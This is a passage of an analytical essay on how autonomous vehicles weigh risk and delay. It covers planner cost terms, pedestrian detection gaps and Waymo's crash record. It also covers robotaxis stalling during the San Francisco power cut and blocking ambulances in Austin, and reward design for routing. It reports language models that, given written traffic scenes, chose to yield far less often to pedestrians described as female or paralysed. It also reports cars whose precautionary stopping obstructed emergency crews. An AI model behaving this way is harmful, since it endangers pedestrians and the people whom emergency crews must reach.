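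With equal weights and no responsibility term, this planner would stay in the middle of the lane in the invented example, because moving over cuts the average risk from 10 to 9.5 in 100 million but raises the difference from 4 to 13. $J_M$ doesn't affect the choice, because hitting the cyclist would do the same harm from either position.

If the risk terms have equal weights, the car can lower its risk cost by endangering its passenger, even when this makes nobody safer. Geisslinger and colleagues do not discuss this flaw in the equality term. Suppose the car could raise the passenger's risk from 3 to 16 without making the cyclist any safer. The average risk would rise by 6.5, but the difference between the two risks would fall by 13, so the risk cost would fall. In general, raising the lowest risk towards the others reduces $J_E$ by twice as much as it increases $J_B$. The Gini coefficient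 has the same problem when it is used to measure inequality in delays.

The responsibility term, $J_R$, also needs care. In the preprint, it adds up the discounted risks but, unlike $J_B$, does not divide them by the number of road users. Taken literally, this formula could reward the car for increasing the risk to a person with a large discount, which the paper says must never happen. Geisslinger and colleagues also accept that software may not be able to tell a careless pedestrian from one who runs into the road to escape an attacker.

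They tested the ethical planner, without the responsibility term, in 2,000 simulated scenarios and compared it with a "selfish" planner that minimised only the car's own risk and another that did not consider risk. Among the 100 highest risks in each group, the car's own risk was close to that under the selfish planner, while risks to other people were significantly lower, especially for pedestrians and cyclists.

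The results of the simulated crashes mostly matched the planner's risk estimates, but pedestrians and cyclists suffered about as much harm with the ethical planner as with the selfish one. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this partly to the small number of crashes. The simulation was also limited because other road users followed fixed paths and didn't react to the car. The planner therefore shifts risk as measured by its own model, but the evidence that it prevents injuries to pedestrians and cyclists is weak.

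### Later attempts

Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, replaced the hand-designed planner with one that learns. It maximises an ordinary driving reward while keeping a separate cost, built from $J_B$, $J_E$ and $J_M$, below a limit. This should make it harder for the planner to offset a high cost with progress than if the cost were a penalty inside the reward. The reward gives 25 points for arriving. It takes off 10 for hitting a vehicle, 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, and also 15 for leaving the road. Li and Okhrin report that, in simulations based on recorded traffic, their planner created less ethical risk than the methods they compared it with and drove no worse. But they kept the equality term, and they assumed that the car accurately detects everyone around it.

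*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) points out that risk also depends on what each person can see. When a car overtakes through another driver's blind spot, its sensors may show that there is enough room, but the other driver doesn't know that. The paper's planner estimates how predictable the car's movements are to others, and can minimise the car's own risk, everyone else's, or the average of both. These options resemble social value orientations of 0, 90 and 45 degrees respectively.

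In 683 scenarios at junctions, merges and on a highway, minimising average risk instead of only the car's own cut the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3%, but raised the car's risk by 7.5 to 8.7%. Minimising only other people's risk led to the highest total risk, because it put the car in much more danger while making others little safer than averaging did. At T-junctions, the planner that minimised average risk covered about 1% less distance than the one that minimised only the car's risk, so it slowed passengers only slightly. As in the earlier study, the other road users did not react to the car, and the researchers chose by hand how uncertain each driver was about it.

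Tolksdorf and colleagues also criticise the 2022 planner for treating risk as the same from both sides of a collision. The criticism seems fair for uncertainty but not for severity, since the harm formula already gives a cyclist and a car very different values.

None of these studies establishes what the weights should be. Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Decision Head*, tried to learn them from people's judgements about 200 unavoidable crashes. The resulting software often sacrificed the car to protect others, even when another choice would have caused fewer casualties. But the judgements came from only two people, who were not asked to imagine buying the car.

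A designer could also deliberately give some people more protection. In simulations reported in *VLM-VPI* (2026), multiplying the safety margin by 1.4 for children cut near-collisions from 10 to 4, and multiplying it by 1.2 for older people cut them from 11 to 5. These counts are small, and the method requires the car to guess a pedestrian's age. Widening the margin for everyone would avoid the guess but slow the car more often.

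### People the software fails to detect

A planner can't account for the risk to someone it hasn't detected. The best-known evidence that detection is unequal is *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* (Li, Sarro and colleagues, 2023), which tested eight pedestrian detectors on street photographs. The first version reported that the share of people missed was 19.67 percentage points higher for children than for adults, and 7.52 points higher for dark-skinned people than for light-skinned people.

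The latest version, retitled *Bias Behind the Wheel*, confirms only the finding about children, with a gap between children and adults of now 20.14 points. The average gap by skin tone has shrunk to 0.44 points, reversed direction, and is not statistically significant. The original title therefore describes a result that the researchers no longer report. The table gives the share of people missed by four of the detectors and the average for all eight.

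| Detector | Adults | Children | Light-skinned | Dark-skinned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.1% | 26.6% | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| YOLOX | 12.6% | 42.5% | 5.2% | 3.8% |
| CSP | 37.7% | 50.4% | 61.4% | 64.8% |
| PRNet | 44.7% | 61.3% | 59.7% | 59.4% |
| Average of all eight | 23.8% | 43.9% | 30.2% | 29.7% |

A better detector helps everyone but can widen the relative gap between groups. Cascade R-CNN missed far fewer children than PRNet, but it missed children five times as often as adults, compared with 1.4 times for PRNet. The photographs contained only 591 children, but the gap persisted when Li and colleagues removed most of the adults to balance the sample. The difference between men and women was not significant overall, but at night six of the eight detectors missed women significantly more often.

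The age gap is probably due to size, since a small body covers fewer pixels. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes simulations in which the difference in detection between large and small bodies disappeared close to the vehicle. A car may therefore detect a child later than an adult rather than miss the child entirely. If a detector recognises a 1.75-metre adult at 50 metres, the same number of pixels corresponds to a 1.10-metre child at about 31 metres. A car that travels at 70 km/h, reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs 41 metres to stop, so it could stop in time for the adult but not for the child.

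Posture also affects detection. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, tested eight detectors on about 195,000 pedestrians and found that they were worse at detecting people seen from the side, as a driver usually sees someone crossing the road. With a minimum confidence of 50%, one detector, Cascade R-CNN, missed 8% of pedestrians and another, ALFNet, missed 44%.

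These miss rates don't apply directly to robotaxis, because the tests used downloadable research software on single photographs. A robotaxi follows a person through many images and combines several cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. But the other sensors are an imperfect backup. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that 13.7% of pedestrians in a standard research dataset were picked up only by the cameras, compared with 5.3% of cars. Small people are probably also harder for a robotaxi to detect at a distance, but the difference could be anywhere from trivial to serious.

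Software might also treat people differently after detecting them, as human drivers already do. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites American research in which Black pedestrians waited about 32% longer for drivers to yield. Some developers now want to use general-purpose language models for driving decisions, so Yoldas and colleagues gave such models written traffic scenes that differed only in the description of the pedestrian. One small model, Qwen-3, chose to stop for 92% of pedestrians whose gender was not given, 61% of those described as female and 10% of those described as paralysed. Llama-3.1 chose to stop at least 95% of the time for every disability description. The models are old and no robotaxi is known to rely on them for yielding, but a company could cheaply run the same test on its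 own software.

### Waymo's crash record

Crash records measure the combined effect of detection, planning and everything else. Waymo (2026) compares its vehicles with human drivers over 271 million miles in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area, up to June 2026. It counts every crash its vehicles were involved in, whoever was at fault. It reports 82% fewer injury crashes overall, 93% fewer involving pedestrians, 86% fewer involving cyclists and 82% fewer involving motorcyclists. An earlier Waymo analysis, over 56.7 million miles, found similar reductions of 92%, 82% and 82% for the same three groups.

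Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* gives some of the differences as numbers of crashes. The last two columns below are calculated from these numbers and the percentages, so they are approximate.

| Crash | Reduction | Fewer crashes | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% | 841 | 1,026 | 185 |
| Serious injury or death | 95% | 55 | 58 | 3 |
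| Injury crash involving a pedestrian | 93% | 86 | 92 | 6 |

The human figure comes from police reports and mileage in the areas where Waymo operates. Because people don't report every crash to the police, Waymo applies a 32% correction to human injury crashes. This raises the human figure, but even without it the reduction would be about three quarters.

An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, supports the result. It examined about 50 million of Waymo's miles from 2021 to 2024. To make the comparison fair, the researchers kept only the crashes that an ordinary person would probably have reported to the police, which was 22% of the reports they reviewed. Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).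 Waymo's injury crashes were 81% less frequent. But ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

The cause of the improvement is less certain than its size. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the objection that Waymo compares new cars full of sensors with an average fleet that includes many old ones, so the result may mostly reflect automatic emergency braking. That matters for judging the software, but pedestrians benefit whichever technology prevents the crash. The crash record also doesn't show whether Waymo's planner gives any weight to other people's risk, because even a planner that ignored that risk would avoid most collisions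 with pedestrians, which are bad for the car too.

Deaths are still too rare to compare separately. Koopman and Widen put the American average at one death per 74 million miles in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024). At that rate, human drivers would have had about four deaths over the distance Waymo has driven.

### When a better average can hide a worse-off group

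Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, argues that reducing total deaths is necessary but not sufficient. In his deliberately extreme example, every car in the United States becomes autonomous and annual road deaths fall from 40,000 to 10,000, but every victim is a child on a school crossing, hit by a speeding car that ran a red light. In a milder example, passengers have no risk of dying and pedestrians have three times their current risk. Total deaths would still fall by more than 40%, but people who can't afford a robotaxi would bear the added risk.

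A simple calculation shows when this can happen. If total crashes fall by a fraction $a$, and a group had a share $s$ of the old total, then the group can be worse off only if

$$s<1-a$$

because even if every remaining crash involved that group, there would be only $1-a$ times the old total. Waymo's 82% reduction could therefore hide an increase only for groups involved in less than 18% of the human drivers' injury crashes. Pedestrians are such a group, at about 9%, but the separate figures show that their crashes fell as well. Among pedestrians, the 93% reduction leaves room for an increase only in groups with less than 7% of the crashes. Wheelchair users might be one. Six crashes are too few to compare smaller groups, and Waymo's headline figures combine all pedestrians.

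The concern about risk transfer is much weaker for pedestrians as a whole than it was a few years ago, at least for Waymo in the places it has driven. It remains unresolved for small groups, for other companies and for dangers that rarely cause a recorded collision, such as passing a stopped school bus or blocking an emergency crew.

Koopman proposes setting several limits and requiring a vehicle to meet all of them. It should be at least as safe as human drivers overall, should not substantially increase the risk to any identifiable group, and should obey traffic rules unless it has a good reason not to. A vehicle that meets these limits doesn't have to be perfect. This approach avoids deciding how many passengers' lives are worth one pedestrian's, which any weighted sum would require. Koopman and Widen report that a European Commission expert group has similarly recommended that no category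 of road user should face more risk than before.

The opposing argument is that people also die when safer cars are delayed. Koopman and Widen describe the best-known version, in which Kalra and Groves (2017) argue that cars just 10% safer than human drivers should go into use without waiting for better ones. In Koopman's example, replacing all driving with such cars would prevent 4,000 deaths a year, and those 4,000 people should count as much as anyone else.

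Waiting would do less harm at today's scale. Waymo drives about 200 million miles a year, and by its own figures, a one-year halt would lead to about 620 more injury crashes if human drivers covered the same distance. But its cars carry no passengers for nearly half of those miles. If the passengers drove themselves instead, the increase would be closer to 260.

I think this is a good argument against halting a service with Waymo's record, but a poor one against requiring the company to slow down near schools or publish crashes by age group, because neither would cause much delay. The hard case is a vehicle that clearly saves lives overall but cannot be made safe for one group. Koopman and Widen quote another researcher's example of a vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants and 100 more pedestrians each year. Koopman's limits would keep it off the road, so 900 more people would die each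 year overall. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to justify to pedestrians why more of them should die to make people in cars safer.

### Crossing the street as a game

Very safe cars may change how pedestrians behave. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) models crossing the street as a game of chicken, in which the pedestrian and the driver each want to go first but also want to avoid a collision. A pedestrian usually gives way to a human driver, who might be distracted, drunk or unwilling to stop.

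Suppose stepping out now saves a pedestrian 10 seconds, and being hit is as bad for them as losing a million seconds. Stepping out is then worthwhile only if the chance of being hit is below about 1 in 100,000. Human drivers may not be reliable enough for that, but if cars always yield, the pedestrian can cross whenever they like. Pedestrians then have priority even without a marked crossing or a signal. But if 300 people an hour step out one at a time and each holds up the traffic for five seconds, cars stand still for 25 minutes of every hour.

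Millard-Ball described several possible outcomes. Cities might accept slower cars and become better places to walk. People in a hurry might keep driving themselves, because pedestrians would still be afraid of human drivers. Or governments might protect the flow of traffic with fences and stricter enforcement against jaywalking. In that case, a reward that favoured pedestrians would have led to rules that could leave them with less freedom than before.

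A manufacturer could respond in software instead. Geisslinger and colleagues suggest that their responsibility term would discourage pedestrians who know a car will stop from abruptly running in front of it. But this only deters pedestrians who believe the car might protect them less, and anyone who runs out without knowing this, such as a small child, bears the same extra risk.

So far, two places that matter for the forecast have moved away from enforcing jaywalking laws. Since 2023, California, where Waymo has driven more than half of its miles, has allowed police to stop people for jaywalking only when there is an immediate danger of a collision. New York City legalised jaywalking in 2024. Neither change was a response to robotaxis, and both could be reversed if traffic slowed. Waymo's record gives pedestrians a reason to trust its cars, but it doesn't show whether pedestrians take advantage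 of them. To find out, researchers would have to count how often people step out in front of robotaxis and human-driven cars on the same streets, and repeat the count as robotaxis become more common.

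## Robotaxis that stop in the road: caution for one car, obstruction for the city

Waymo's crash figures would not include a car that stopped across a street and held up an ambulance, because the car would have hit nothing. Robotaxis do stop like this, usually as a precaution. When the software can't determine what a situation requires, standing still generally has the lowest crash risk of the car's options, at least on a city street.

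The car can also send a request to remote assistants, staff who help guide it from a distance, and wait for their answer. In an invented example, a robotaxi reaches a junction where the traffic lights are out. Its chance of a crash is 1 in 100,000 if it crosses at once and 1 in a million if it waits for an assistant to confirm, and a crash is as bad as 10 million seconds of delay. Crossing at once is therefore as bad as 100 seconds of delay, and waiting $w$ seconds is as bad as $w+10$. If only the robotaxi's own passenger counts, waiting is better whenever the answer comes within 90 seconds. If eight drivers stuck behind it count too, waiting is as bad as $9w+10$ seconds of delay, and the limit falls to 10 seconds.

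If remote assistants usually answer in 20 seconds, waiting for them is the right choice for the passenger, though not for other road users. If they take ten minutes, waiting is wrong for the passenger too, but a car with a fixed rule to wait for an answer will still wait.

### The same rule in hundreds of cars

Human drivers react differently at a dark junction, and a timid driver usually has a bolder one behind. One company's robotaxis run the same software, so a scene that makes one car hesitate will probably make the others hesitate too. The cars also depend on the same remote staff.

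A simple queue shows what follows. Let $N$ be the number of cars in the area, $r$ the number of requests each moving car sends per minute, and $C$ the number of requests the staff can answer per minute. A waiting car sends no new requests. If $Nr$ is below $C$, the staff keep up. If it is above, the number of waiting cars $L$ grows until the cars still moving send only as many requests as the staff can answer:

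$$(N-L)\,r=C,\quad\text{so}\quad L=N-\frac{C}{r}$$

Suppose each moving car meets a dark signal every two minutes and requests help at one in ten of them, so $r=0.05$, and the staff can answer 30 requests a minute. With 400 cars, hardly any wait. With 800, about 200 are standing still at any time, and each waits nearly seven minutes. With 1,600, about 1,000 are standing still, and the wait is 33 minutes. The staff can keep up with the requests from at most 600 moving cars, so each car the company adds beyond 600 leaves one more standing still. A trial with 400 cars would not have revealed this problem.

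In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) describe an earlier case in which a line of robotaxis stopped in San Francisco, reportedly because a concert elsewhere in the city had overloaded the mobile network. They asked what would happen if an earthquake or another event disrupted communications or traffic signals, a question that was partly answered in December 2025.

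### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Fortune (2025) reported that some Waymo cars stopped at dark traffic lights with their hazard lights flashing, while others stopped in the middle of junctions and forced drivers to swerve around them.

Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, and its cars crossed more than 7,000 of them that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But the cars sometimes requested confirmation first, and the power cut produced so many requests at once that a backlog built up. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation step as a precaution when its service was new and was now adapting it to the size of its fleet. As in the queue example, a rule that worked for a small fleet failed for a large one.

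Waymo (2026), a filing to the state's Public Utilities Commission, gives a timeline. The first signals went dark around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above normal. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 pm and began parking its cars or recalling them to the depot.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area, and the fleet recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. These stops add up to at least 53 hours, though Waymo points out that the count includes stops in ordinary traffic jams. In over 96% of cases the car later drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest.

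Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads the city's emergency management department, testified at a hearing on 2 March 2026 that her staff had called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and that one caller had spent 53 minutes on hold, The Voice of San Francisco reported. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo's executives directly. Carroll objected that police and fire crews had become a default roadside assistance service for the company.

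The most serious claim comes from SFCTA, the city's transport authority, which says that at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services. It says they delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. SFCTA doesn't report what happened to the patient. It also says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, mistaking the number of stops for the number of cars. In its filing, Waymo declines to speculate about what emergency crews experienced and mentions only two cars that crews had to move.

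At the hearing, Waymo apologised and took responsibility for the poor communication. Its representatives said the company had not cancelled trips immediately because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations. They said it had about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. They would not say how long its cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more capacity.

Waymo blames the citywide gridlock mainly on the power cut and the number of dark signals. That is probably right, since police had to direct traffic and the city had told residents to stay at home. But nobody has published an estimate of how much delay the robotaxis added.

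### Austin, 1 March 2026

A day before that hearing, Waymo cars got in the way of crews responding to a mass shooting in Austin's bar district. Four people died, including the gunman, and 15 were injured. The first emergency call came at 1:58 am. About eight minutes later, a Waymo car on its way to pick up a passenger stopped across Nueces Street in front of an ambulance, which took another route, according to an emergency service commander quoted in the Austin Chronicle. A bystander's video shows a police officer talking to the company through the car's speaker system. After at least a minute, the car drove into a parking garage.

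A spokesperson for the emergency service told Axios that the car had briefly interfered with one ambulance's access but had not significantly affected patient care (*Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting*, 2026). The service's chief, Robert Luckritz, said he did not believe the stop had affected patient outcomes, because more than 20 units had responded and crews were on the scene within 57 seconds (FOX 7 Austin, *Austin 6th Street shooting*). Other crews had therefore been working for several minutes when the car blocked this ambulance.

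These statements concern the ambulance in the video. At a city meeting in April, a fire battalion chief described a second obstruction, which happened a few minutes after the first. Firefighters had set up a corridor for ambulances, but four or five Waymo cars were queued at a junction on it, and ambulances were backing up behind them. Officers and firefighters waved the cars on for several minutes, through several cycles of the traffic light. The cars moved only after the crews contacted remote assistance.

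Austin expects companies to set up a geofence, a boundary that their cars must not cross, about 1,000 feet around a major emergency, but the one on 1 March came late and was much smaller. Waymo did not attend the April meeting. It told the Chronicle that it had already answered officials' questions and given them a confidential account of the event that included planned improvements.

### What the wider record contains

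The Chronicle reports that by April, Austin's public database listed 248 incidents involving autonomous vehicles since 2023, including collisions, near misses, stalled cars and cars that ignored police directions. City staff compile the database from other departments' reports and residents' calls, and the City of Austin's *Autonomous Vehicles* page warns that nobody validates the reports and that many incidents may be missing. The total covers several companies and isn't adjusted for how far their cars drove. It shows that the problem recurs, but not whether robotaxis obstruct crews more often than human drivers do or whether robotaxis are improving.

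The risk may fall unevenly across the city. In an older count by San Francisco's fire department, 11 of the 74 incidents reported by August 2023 were in or near the Tenderloin, a small, poor district that needs emergency crews unusually often. Koopman and Widen, who cite the figures, note that no incident definitively harmed anyone. The clustering may only reflect the district's many emergency calls, but its residents are also most at risk when crews arrive late.

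In July 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, wrote to every developer of driverless systems. The letter (NHTSA, 2026) describes a clear pattern of vehicles driving into emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, or failing to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. It rejects the defence that emergencies are rare "edge cases", tells companies to focus on the problem immediately, and announces meetings with them by the end of the month.

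The companies' answers at those meetings do not appear to be public, and Waymo declined to comment when Axios (2026) asked about the letter. *Waymo Handles 50,000 Emergency Vehicle Encounters a Week*, from a less established outlet, Live in the Future, attributes that figure to a Waymo spokesperson and says it covers California alone. If the figure is right, the great majority of encounters must go well, but a failure in one of every 10,000 would still mean five failures a week.

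On 30 July, NHTSA opened a public consultation on new guidance covering emergency crews and remote assistance. According to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026), members of Congress also introduced a bill that would require emergency hotlines, geofencing and enforceable performance standards. Common rules for remote staff would be new. Senator Ed Markey questioned the companies earlier in the year and found that their standards and qualifications for these workers varied widely (Markey, 2026).

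California's main intervention concerned cars that failed to stop. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on US Route 101. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo then suspended freeway rides in all its markets (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo replied that the construction-zone encounters had involved no injuries or collisions.

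The ban lasts until Waymo shows that its corrections work. The department had reason to ask for proof, because the November incidents came after Waymo had made corrections for similar ones in May (CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). A week later, Waymo announced two more recalls, one over closed freeway lanes and one over junctions where officers direct traffic. It had finished the software update for the junctions but was still working on the one for freeway lanes (The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*).

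### Reward, perception or remote support?

The evidence is mixed on whether these stops all result from a reward that counts the car's own crash risk and ignores the people stuck behind it.

Remote support was the immediate failure in the power cut. The cars recognised dark signals and had a rule for crossing them. In Fortune, Koopman called the episode an operational management failure and did not blame the cars' software. A planner with a broader reward would still have waited for remote support to answer if a company rule required it. But it might have pulled over before the junction to wait, if its reward gave weight to delays for the drivers behind. A broader reward might also have affected how the company wrote the rule, because a rule to wait indefinitely gives no weight to other people's time.

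In Austin, a failure to understand people seems more likely. A police lieutenant said that robotaxis obeyed traffic signals more reliably than officers' directions. But the cars on the ambulance corridor stayed put while the light changed several times, so obeying the signal doesn't fully explain why they didn't move. They may have misread the hand signals, or they may have detected an emergency scene and stayed still as a precaution. The car on Nueces Street may have had a different problem. *Waymo Robotaxi Briefly Blocks Austin Ambulance During Mass Shooting Response*, a summary by the aggregator Particle.news, reports that Waymo said the car had found the road blocked, begun a U-turn and then yielded. If so, it stopped to give way in a position that blocked the street.

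A recall from December 2025 is the best evidence that robotaxis' failures can't be explained simply by software that ignores other road users. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo discloses that its software already included features to avoid impeding buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, the company changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, when a car had stopped for a school bus with its stop arm out, the software sometimes wrongly classified the car as blocking the bus, and the car drove past it. The cars hit nobody, but Waymo knew of 12 citations.

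So Waymo's objective already covered more than the car's own trip, and the broader part caused the danger because it relied on a bad prediction. Waymo's fix prioritised staying still for a school bus over getting out of the way. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had failed. Most of the violations it is examining happened after Waymo said the fix was in place.

The freeway incidents are harder to classify. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes this to the cars giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. The first would be a fault in the objective and the second a fault in perception. The remedy changed both, so its results can't show which fault caused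 the incidents.

An engineer with the cars' logs could separate these explanations by replaying an incident in simulation and changing one thing at a time:

| Change in the replay | If the car now behaves well, the likely fault is in |
|---|---|
| Give the planner a correct description of the scene, such as "officer waving this car on" | Perception or prediction |
| Keep the original description but add a cost for delaying other people | The reward |
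| Keep both but have the remote assistant answer in ten seconds | Remote support |

More than one change might work, which would mean the company had several ways to prevent the stop. If none worked, the engineer would next examine the layer that checks trajectories, or the rules that override the planner.

A regulator could learn a lot from just four facts about each long stop: when the car sent its request, when an assistant answered, when the car moved, and whether it had a safe place to pull over. If nearly all the cars in San Francisco moved within seconds of an answer, the queue for assistants caused the long stops. If many stayed where they were, or passed an empty kerb before stopping in a junction, the software was also at fault.

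### A car that hits nothing in an unsafe system

Some engineers would not call the cars' behaviour during the power cut a safety failure. ISO 26262, an industry standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. It counts only physical injury as harm and covers only hazards caused by a malfunction. A car that waits at a dark junction as designed has not malfunctioned, and it does not directly injure anyone.

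A companion standard, ISO 21448, also covers "functional insufficiencies", which include gaps in what designers asked a system to do. NHTSA's letter uses the same term for vehicles that can't deal with emergency scenes, so the term can also cover obstruction. Koopman and Widen think relying on this would be a mistake, because a company that mainly wants to comply will interpret a standard in whatever way costs it least.

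Their own definition of acceptable safety is a set of constraints, like Koopman's limits on crash risk, but it would count harm to society as a loss, as well as injury and damage. Risk would include patterns of losses, so a hundred cars that stop together could count for more than a hundred separate stops. Two of their suggested constraints are especially relevant to San Francisco. One would require a robotaxi to pull out of the traffic lanes when a fire engine is near with its lights and siren on, however low the software's estimate of the collision risk. The other would keep a robotaxi off a road where another is already stuck.

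Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method for finding such constraints. It treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when every part works as designed. An analyst begins with the losses to prevent and the conditions that lead to them. For the power cut, the losses include deaths and injuries among people whom emergency crews reach too late. The dangerous condition is a robotaxi standing where other people need to pass. This suggests a constraint requiring any car that can't proceed to clear the way within a set time, even if no assistant answers.

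The next step is to map who controls what, and what information each of them has. On 20 December, the software controlled the car but deferred to remote assistants. Waymo's managers decided whether the service kept running. The city could not give the cars orders, so it had to phone the company. The analyst then looks for actions that someone failed to take, took wrongly, took at the wrong time or kept up for too long, and asks why each decision seemed reasonable at the time.

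| Who or what was in control | Unsafe action | Why it seemed reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| The car's software | Stood in a lane or junction until an answer came | Crossing at the wrong moment could kill someone, and answers usually came quickly |
| Remote assistants | Answered too late | The system had coped with smaller power cuts |
| Waymo's managers | Suspended the service nearly an hour after requests surged | Passengers were mid-trip, and the utility's forecasts for restoring power were too optimistic |
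| City emergency staff | Could not get cars moved while on hold | The hotline was the official channel |

The events in this table can end in a blocked ambulance even if no component breaks. A better planner alone would not have been enough. Managers could have suspended the service earlier if they had received a warning when requests began to climb, and the city could have cleared streets sooner if someone had answered the phone.

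Waymo has since changed several of these controls. Its filing describes automatic alerts for a sudden rise in requests about dark signals. It has also given its hotline staff more training and begun to sort operational problems by urgency. State legislation sets a deadline for robotaxis to respond to emergency geofences. A city supervisor gave the deadline as 30 seconds and contrasted it with the roughly 50 minutes that staff had spent on hold.

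Koopman and Widen consider mapping every control in a city usually too large a task for a vehicle's safety team, so they prefer simple limits on behaviour. But these limits can conflict, as they did when the software had to choose between staying still for a school bus and getting out of its way. A designer has to rank the limits in advance, and the ranking works only if the car correctly recognises the situation.

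Waymo's main fix needs the same scrutiny. The company can now tell all its cars about a regional power cut, so that they cross dark junctions without contacting remote staff (ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026)). That should prevent the queue, but it also removes a human check from every car in the area at once. During the December power cut, police were directing traffic at some of the dark junctions. If the software treats those junctions as four-way stops and misses the officer, many cars could make the same mistake within minutes while moving through the junctions.

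## Frameworks for deciding what a reward function should cover

An engineer can replay a stalled robotaxi's log to find which part of the system failed, but only if someone has already decided what the car should have done. Marginal cost and the price of anarchy also depend on a prior decision, because both compare total delays and someone has to choose whose delay to count.

### A short cut past a school

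Suppose a robotaxi fleet's routing software sends cars down a side street past a primary school because it is 40 seconds quicker than the main road. Between eight and nine each morning, 300 cars take this route, saving their passengers a total of 200 minutes. The cars keep to the speed limit and hit nobody, but the 400 children who cross the street on foot during that hour each wait 15 seconds longer for a gap, a total of 100 minutes.

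| What the reward counts | Minutes saved | Does the fleet use the street? |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers' time only | 200 | Yes |
| Everyone's time equally | 100 | Yes |
| Everyone's time, with a child's minute counted three times | −100 | No |
| Everyone's time equally, after 100 children stop walking | 125 | Yes |

In the last row, some parents have decided the street is too busy and now drive their children to school. Fewer children wait at the kerb, so the route scores better even though the street has become worse. A reward that also counted traffic from the parents' cars might correct this, but a designer would have to anticipate that traffic.

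Something similar has happened with human drivers. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) attributes congestion on suburban roads in Los Gatos, California, partly to navigation software that recommended a short cut too small for the number of drivers who took it.

### Five abstraction traps

Every model leaves things out, which computer scientists call abstraction. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) identifies five problems this can cause when engineers build systems for social settings, focusing on fairness in machine learning. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) applies the same five problems to other fields, including autonomous vehicles.

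| Trap | Definition | On the school street |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Failing to model the whole system that is supposed to be safe or fair | The routing model contains cars but no children |
| Portability | Using a solution designed for one setting in another where it doesn't fit | A rule that worked on main roads now applies to side streets |
| Formalism | Relying on mathematics that misses important parts of the human context | "Safe" means no collisions, while parents care whether they can predict what the cars will do |
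| Ripple effect | Failing to understand how a technology changes the society around it | Parents start driving their children to school |
| Solutionism | Believing that technology alone can solve a social or political problem | Engineers tune the reward when the city could close the street for an hour |

Andrus and colleagues recommend working through this list of traps from the bottom up, so that a team first asks whether a technical solution is worth designing. The order can change the outcome. A team that starts with framing will add children to the model and then argue about how much weight to give them, while one that starts with solutionism might ask the city to close the street to through traffic, and would then only need to update the cars' map.

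Every model leaves something out, though, so a critic can always accuse its designers of falling into the framing trap. After the children, the team could add the parents' cars, the noise in the classrooms and the price of nearby houses without ever completing the list. The traps help a team find omissions but not decide which ones matter. Andrus and colleagues would address this by training graduate students in clinics, like those for law and medical students, where they would work closely with the people a system affects. A student who spent a month at the school gate would probably learn what to include, but the proposal is untested.

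### Why the school street falls between research fields

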